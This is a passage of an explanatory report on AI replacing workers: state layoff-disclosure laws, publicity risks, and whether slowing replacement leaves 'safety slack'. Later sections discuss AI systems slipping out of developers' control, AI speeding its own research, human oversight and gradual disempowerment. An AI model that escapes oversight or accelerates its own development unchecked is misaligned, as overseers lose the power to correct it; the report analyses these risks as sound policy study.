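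Dismissed workers may not know why they lost their jobs either. In a Gallup poll from June 2026, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause of their layoff, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Employers attributed about a fifth of the year's announced cuts to AI. The figures cover different people and periods, but the gap is large enough to make both hard to trust.

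### Laws that require employers to say so

Federal and state laws known as WARN acts already require American employers to give notice of large layoffs. New York added a question about AI and automation to its notices in 2025. Giella reports that no employer cited AI over the following year. Either AI caused none of those layoffs or some employers did not report its role. It is quite plausible that some did not report it, because an employer that praises AI to investors has little to gain from naming it on a public form as a cause of layoffs.

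Other states have nevertheless adopted similar rules:

| Measure | What employers must report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff notice | Whether AI or automation contributed to the layoff | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether layoffs that require a notice are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Whether AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination, in a notice to the workers | Signed on 30 September, in force from July 2027 |
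| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, including posts left unfilled | Passed in June, no signature reported |

California's law also requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and to study AI's effect on hiring. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it with other workplace laws, including one that bars employers from relying on AI to decide whom to fire, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

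New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies. It would fine them up to $500 a day for failing to report. Its sponsor, state senator Michelle Hinchey, wanted to tax companies that replaced workers, but dropped the tax because she had no good answer about where the money would go.

The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in September (*New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation*, 2026), and Giella does not list it among the state laws in force on 3 December. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide. In November, she vetoed a bill on AI accuracy warnings as too inflexible (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026). But she objected to that bill partly over free speech, which is less of an issue for a report on staffing.

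Honest employers may also struggle to answer the questions. Suppose ten accountants start using AI, two leave over the next year, and the firm finds it can manage with eight. It could attribute the two empty posts to AI, to slow business or to ordinary turnover. David Kertai of ITIF, the think tank that opposes a compute tax, similarly objects in National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive and that the bill does not distinguish this from replacing them.

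The New York act would probably put little pressure on individual firms, because the state would publish totals by industry, region and size of business (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). A customer could learn, for example, that insurers had left 3,000 posts unfilled, but not which ones. Better data could still help legislators.

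Another New York bill, the State Assembly's *Automation Displacement Protection Act* (2026), would require employers to give 90 days' notice before AI or other automation displaced 25 employees or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The state would list employers that broke the rules on a public register and deny them state subsidies for five years. A company that gave proper notice would not be listed, however many people it replaced.

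### Which firms have most to lose

Bad publicity matters most to a company that sells directly to people who know its name and can easily switch. Duolingo's users, for example, could delete the app in seconds. A payroll processor is less exposed because it sells to finance departments that compare prices and error rates, and few of the employees it pays have heard of it. The suppliers behind Klarna's customer service are also less exposed, since a shopper who objects to losing a human agent will blame Klarna.

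Some consumer brands seem willing to risk bad publicity. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts announced job cuts, told Giella that the employers citing AI in November included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Shoppers may know a detergent brand without knowing who makes it, and changing insurers takes effort. Customers who want to leave also need a rival that still employs people. The first bank to close its call centres might lose customers to other banks, but once every bank has closed them, customers gain nothing by switching.

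Leaving vacancies unfilled rarely makes the news and exposes a firm to much less criticism than layoffs do. "So we're simply not recruiting, which means that we can avoid doing layoffs," Klarna's chief, Siemiatkowski, said in HRreview's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. Klarna still got publicity because he talked about it constantly. A company that didn't publicize the approach could halve its staff the same way, and its customers might never notice.

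## Whether slower replacement gives more time for AI safety

If a rule keeps a bookkeeper in her job for three more years, she gains three years' pay. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI hope such delays would also leave the world better prepared for more capable systems. These dangers include cyberattacks by criminals using AI, serious accidents, and AI systems that their developers can no longer control. *Safety slack* is the extra time or human oversight that slower deployment leaves for reducing these risks.

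Delaying the replacement of workers helps AI safety only if the delay slows something that creates risk, someone uses the extra time to make AI safer, and the delay does not end in a sudden jump that undoes the benefit.

### When a delay is useful

Waiting a year before letting AI systems run power stations unsupervised could make people much safer, but the same delay for matching invoices would hardly help, because mistakes there do little harm and are easy to correct. Job protections mostly depend on how well organised the workers are and whether their work can move elsewhere. These factors have little to do with how dangerous it would be to replace the workers with AI.

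Even a short delay can leave time for useful work. METR needed eleven weeks to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A tax that delayed replacement by three months would give an evaluator time for one study of that length.

Nobody has to use the time gained from slower replacement to make AI safer. New York's law on public employees kept its job protections but lost its requirements for human review. It may keep AI out of a benefits office for years without anyone checking whether AI is safe to use there.

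### Whether lower sales would slow development

AI developers pay for computing power partly with revenue from employers who buy their products. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which more revenue pays for more computing. If frictions kept employers from buying AI, developers would have less money for computing, which would slow development as well as deployment.

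How much time slower replacement would gain depends on how fast AI companies' sales are growing. Todd estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. At the eightfold rate, frictions that halved sales would set developers back by four months, and frictions that reduced sales by 10% would set them back by less than three weeks. The delay would be longer if frictions also reduced the growth rate. A fall from eightfold to fourfold would by itself put developers eight months behind after two years. These calculations assume that spending on development follows sales, which may not be true while investors are willing to fund development.

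Investors could also lose confidence if taxes or licensing rules reduced the profits they expect from AI, and developers and cloud companies would then probably find it harder to borrow. This is an inference from a Bank of England warning, and nobody has measured the effect. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank also warned that share prices still looked high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits expected from AI, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before.

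The closest thing to a test came on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections and the votes against data centres. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 9%, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes the fall to fears that the results would slow the AI boom. The analyst Dan Ives expected developers to drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. He also expected growth in the industry's capital spending to peak in 2027, instead of in 2028 or 2029 as he had previously forecast.

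Politics can clearly affect AI companies' share prices, but a fall in those prices does not by itself mean slower research. Ives expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 anyway. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States, which would be leakage. On 16 November the Nasdaq was still more than 10% below its October peak, but EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drop Exposes Questions Over AI Spending and Power Demand* (2026) cautions that market data alone do not establish a broader change in investors' thinking.

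A slowdown caused by a financial crash would also be a poor time to work on safety. A developer that suddenly ran short of money might cut its safety staff first, or release a product before it was ready.

### Money that arrives before the sales

Anthropic's finances show how long a developer could keep operating if sales disappointed. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of its filing to sell shares to the public. If Anthropic had paid a 3% tax on that revenue without raising its prices, it would have owed $489 million, or 0.4% of its cash and investments. The share sale was expected to raise another $100 billion.

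The filing also lists $630 billion of contracts for computing capacity. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value, so it must pay for about $441 billion of capacity even if customers don't want it. Anthropic is therefore vulnerable if sales stay low for years, but weak sales would not quickly reduce its computing power.

Over a shorter period, weak sales could even speed up research. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research. If frictions reduced customers' use by a third, the developer could move 20 units to research, increasing its research computing by half. The lost revenue would eventually reduce how much new capacity it could buy, but a friction that lasted only a year or two might end before that happened.

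### AI research inside the laboratories

Much of the concern about losing control of AI involves developers using it to build better AI, and few of the obstacles to replacing workers apply there. AI researchers need no licence, hardly any belong to a union, and customers never see them at work. Casar's bill would tax tokens sold or revenue from AI, so it would not tax a company's own use of its models. A charge for lost jobs would not affect a laboratory that was still hiring.

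The best evidence on how much AI speeds up this research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

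METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

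The increase in the pace of progress has been measured, though only roughly, and the share due to AI is closer to a guess. METR puts that share at perhaps 80%. Lifland and colleagues use this estimate to calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, and that figure is the main basis for their 2027 forecasts. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power as well.

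Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress is 46% faster. Doubling both makes it twice as fast.

The same model can be used to estimate roughly how the investment channel could affect software progress. Halving the computing power available for research would slow progress by 27%. But if AI had meanwhile made research labour four times as productive, progress would still be 57% faster than at the start, even with this cut. In the example of the developer with idle capacity, the 50% increase in research computing would speed up progress by 20%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the exponents are assumptions.

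Some limits do apply directly to the laboratories. Anthropic has set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which it defines as roughly double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company has told investors that it may soon reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

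In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to news items in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). OpenAI then also called for a slower pace, but didn't commit to specific measures. This was a change from October, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's filing to mean that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay may be short, but it affects development directly, and Anthropic's reasons were safety and self-improvement, not jobs.

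### People who can refuse

Slower replacement can also help safety by preserving human oversight. A worker may notice a problem, ask a question, warn a regulator or refuse to continue. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

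Suppose a harmful plan needs ten employees, each with a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 65%. If AI takes over eight of the jobs, the chance falls to 19%, so replacing only some of the workers can remove most of the protection employees provide.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but they often don't. Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission because managers set impossible sales targets. A few objected, but the practice continued for years. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also be less willing to criticise their employers.

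AI systems can refuse harmful requests too, and a well-trained one might refuse more reliably than a frightened employee. But ten copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision, so they provide much less protection than ten people who think differently. An owner with full control of a model may also be able to stop it from refusing. The Bank of England says recent incidents illustrate how hard it is to align and control single AI agents and groups of them, which is a reason to keep people involved for now.

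Slowing replacement can save a job without keeping a person where these problems would appear. For example, a firm could let AI approve payments and move the payments clerk to reception. Rules that require a licensed person to review the AI's work do more for oversight, provided the reviewer has time to check it.

### Whether governments and firms serve people because they need workers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that does not require any AI system to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People exert some influence deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and some because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers.

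About 60% of American national income goes to labour. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and people would have less influence as customers. Strikes would matter less, and an industry that people refused to work in could use AI instead. A government that relied on taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, because companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence politics. People might eventually be unable to regain control, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

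In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare this future to the resource curse, in which states that get their revenue from oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax them. They expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to have a stronger version of the same incentive. Most federal tax revenue in the United States comes from labour, so the change there would be very large.

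If these arguments are right, slower replacement preserves the bargaining power people need to demand safety laws, among other things. Both arguments are predictions, since no country has yet tried to run an economy with little human labour. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Frictions that interrupted this progress would therefore change the predicted outcome as well as delay it.

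Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has used much of the money to benefit its citizens. Pensioners also do well in many democracies because they vote, even though few of them work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and that Norway still taxes its workers heavily. But the examples suggest that good institutions can protect people for some time after their labour becomes less important.

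A subsidy can also preserve workers' wages without preserving their bargaining power. If New Jersey paid a company to keep bookkeepers whose work AI could do, the bookkeepers would have an income, but a strike would hardly disturb the company. Firemen on diesel locomotives did little essential work, but they could still stop the trains because the rules required them to be there. A token tax could even make the problem worse, because if it became an important source of revenue, the government would have a financial interest in AI companies selling more.

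### What a delay could cost

Frictions in one country may help developers elsewhere. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each sell $20 billion of AI a year. The careful one makes 80% of its sales in countries with strict rules, and the careless one makes 20% of its sales there. If the rules reduce sales in those countries by 25%, the careful developer loses $4 billion in annual sales and the careless one loses $1 billion.

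Rules can also favour careful developers. A drug regulator that demands evidence before letting AI write prescriptions rewards companies that have done the testing. A token tax, by contrast, applies to safe and unsafe systems alike. It may also push employers towards models they can download and run themselves. These are harder to tax, and skilled users can often remove their safeguards.

Delay also postpones benefits, including some for safety. Robotaxis might prevent injuries, and AI that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them before criminals exploit them. A rule that kept such a tool out of hospitals to protect technicians' jobs could leave patients' records exposed.

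Developers also learn from failures that appear only in use. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is a 90% chance that nobody will see it in the first 1,000. In 100,000 uses, it would appear about ten times. Waymo's trouble with construction zones became apparent because its cars were on real roads.

Learning from failures is a good reason to use AI early when the failures are small and reversible, as when a chatbot misquotes a refund policy, but not when a single failure could do irreparable harm, because people can't learn by repeating such failures. Restricting the most dangerous uses while permitting harmless ones would provide experience at lower risk, but measures designed to save jobs rarely distinguish uses by how dangerous they are.

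### The overhang argument

Critics of pausing AI training have also warned of an *overhang*, in which developers might collect better chips during the pause and then train a far more powerful model as soon as it ended. A rule that kept employers from using AI could have a similar effect. If laboratories kept improving AI in the meantime, employers could adopt much more capable systems as soon as the rule ended.

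Suppose the capability of the best AI systems doubles every year, and a rule holds the capability of the systems in use constant for three years and then ends.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years, when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems available | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Systems in use without the rule | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Systems in use with the rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

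Under the rule, employers, regulators and courts have three years with little to adjust to, and then face three doublings at once instead of one a year.

The total increase is seven units either way, so if harm were proportional to each increase, the rule would not change the total harm. The argument holds only if large increases are disproportionately harmful. If harm rose with the square of each increase, gradual use would cause 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 units of harm and the sudden change 49. Large increases may well be disproportionately harmful, since a regulator who can investigate one new kind of accident at a time could be overwhelmed by several. But nobody has measured how steeply the harm rises.

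If the rule also slowed development, the jump would be smaller. If capability grew by half each year instead of doubling, the best systems would reach only 3.4 after three years. The overhang is therefore largest when a friction slows deployment but not development, as most job protections do.

The main reply is that later adopters have better tools and more knowledge. If developers halved the failure rate for a given level of capability each year, an eightfold more capable system after three years would be no more dangerous than the original. If the failure rate fell by only a quarter a year, the new system would be 3.4 times as dangerous.

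This reply works best for local frictions, because people elsewhere keep using the systems and finding their faults. If New York admits robotaxis in 2030, it will benefit from years of mistakes in Phoenix and Tampa. A worldwide rule would produce much less of this experience. But local frictions do little to slow AI development, so the places that learn the most by waiting may have little effect on its pace.

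Ending a rule need not cause a sudden jump in automation. AT&T typically spent two to three years preparing an exchange for automatic switching, and many firms would need time to reorganise around AI, though probably less if AI could do much of the reorganising. Governments can also relax rules in stages, as Oregon did for petrol pumps and Utah is doing for prescriptions. A fixed expiry date is riskier because the rule ends whatever the state of the technology. New York's protection for public employees expires in 2028, and the eastern dockers' ban on full automation expires in 2030.

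### Which frictions provide the most slack

This ranking starts with the frictions most likely to give more time for AI safety. The order is a judgement, because researchers have measured how some of these frictions affect jobs but not how they affect AI risks.

| Friction | Development | Deployment | Human oversight | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing and staffing rules | Little effect | Block or delay AI in particular tasks | Keep a person responsible or present | Measured: people stayed in the jobs. Inferred: their presence makes AI safer |
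| 2. Local bans | Data centre bans may make computing scarcer | Robotaxi bans keep the cars out of some places | Little effect, unless a rule requires a monitor | Measured: share prices fell after the votes. Inferred: development will slow |
| 3. Taxes | Slight effect at the proposed rates | Delay of days to months | None | Inferred from AI prices and economic models |
| 4. Job-tied subsidies | Hardly any effect | May delay replacement, mainly in small firms | Keep people employed, but not necessarily supervising AI | Measured: British grants raised employment in small firms. Inferred: any effect on AI |
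| 5. Publicity | No clear effect | Sometimes changes a firm's plans, more often its wording | Sometimes keeps a person available to customers | Measured: complaints and slower user growth. Inferred: any effect on safety |

Licensing rules rank first because they can require a responsible person where an AI system might do harm, and that requirement still applies when AI gets cheaper. They have almost no effect on research inside laboratories. If only AI development mattered, data centre bans would rank first, since a shortage of computing power affects research as well as sales. But developers can build elsewhere, and opponents of a new data centre have no say over how existing ones are used.

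A higher tax could move up the list, but its revenue may help safety more than the delay would. METR's eleven-week study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. If each cost $500,000 a year, the $489 million from a 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would pay for more than 1,800 such studies. Finding enough qualified people would be much harder than paying them. The three main tax bills in Congress would also spend the money on workers instead.
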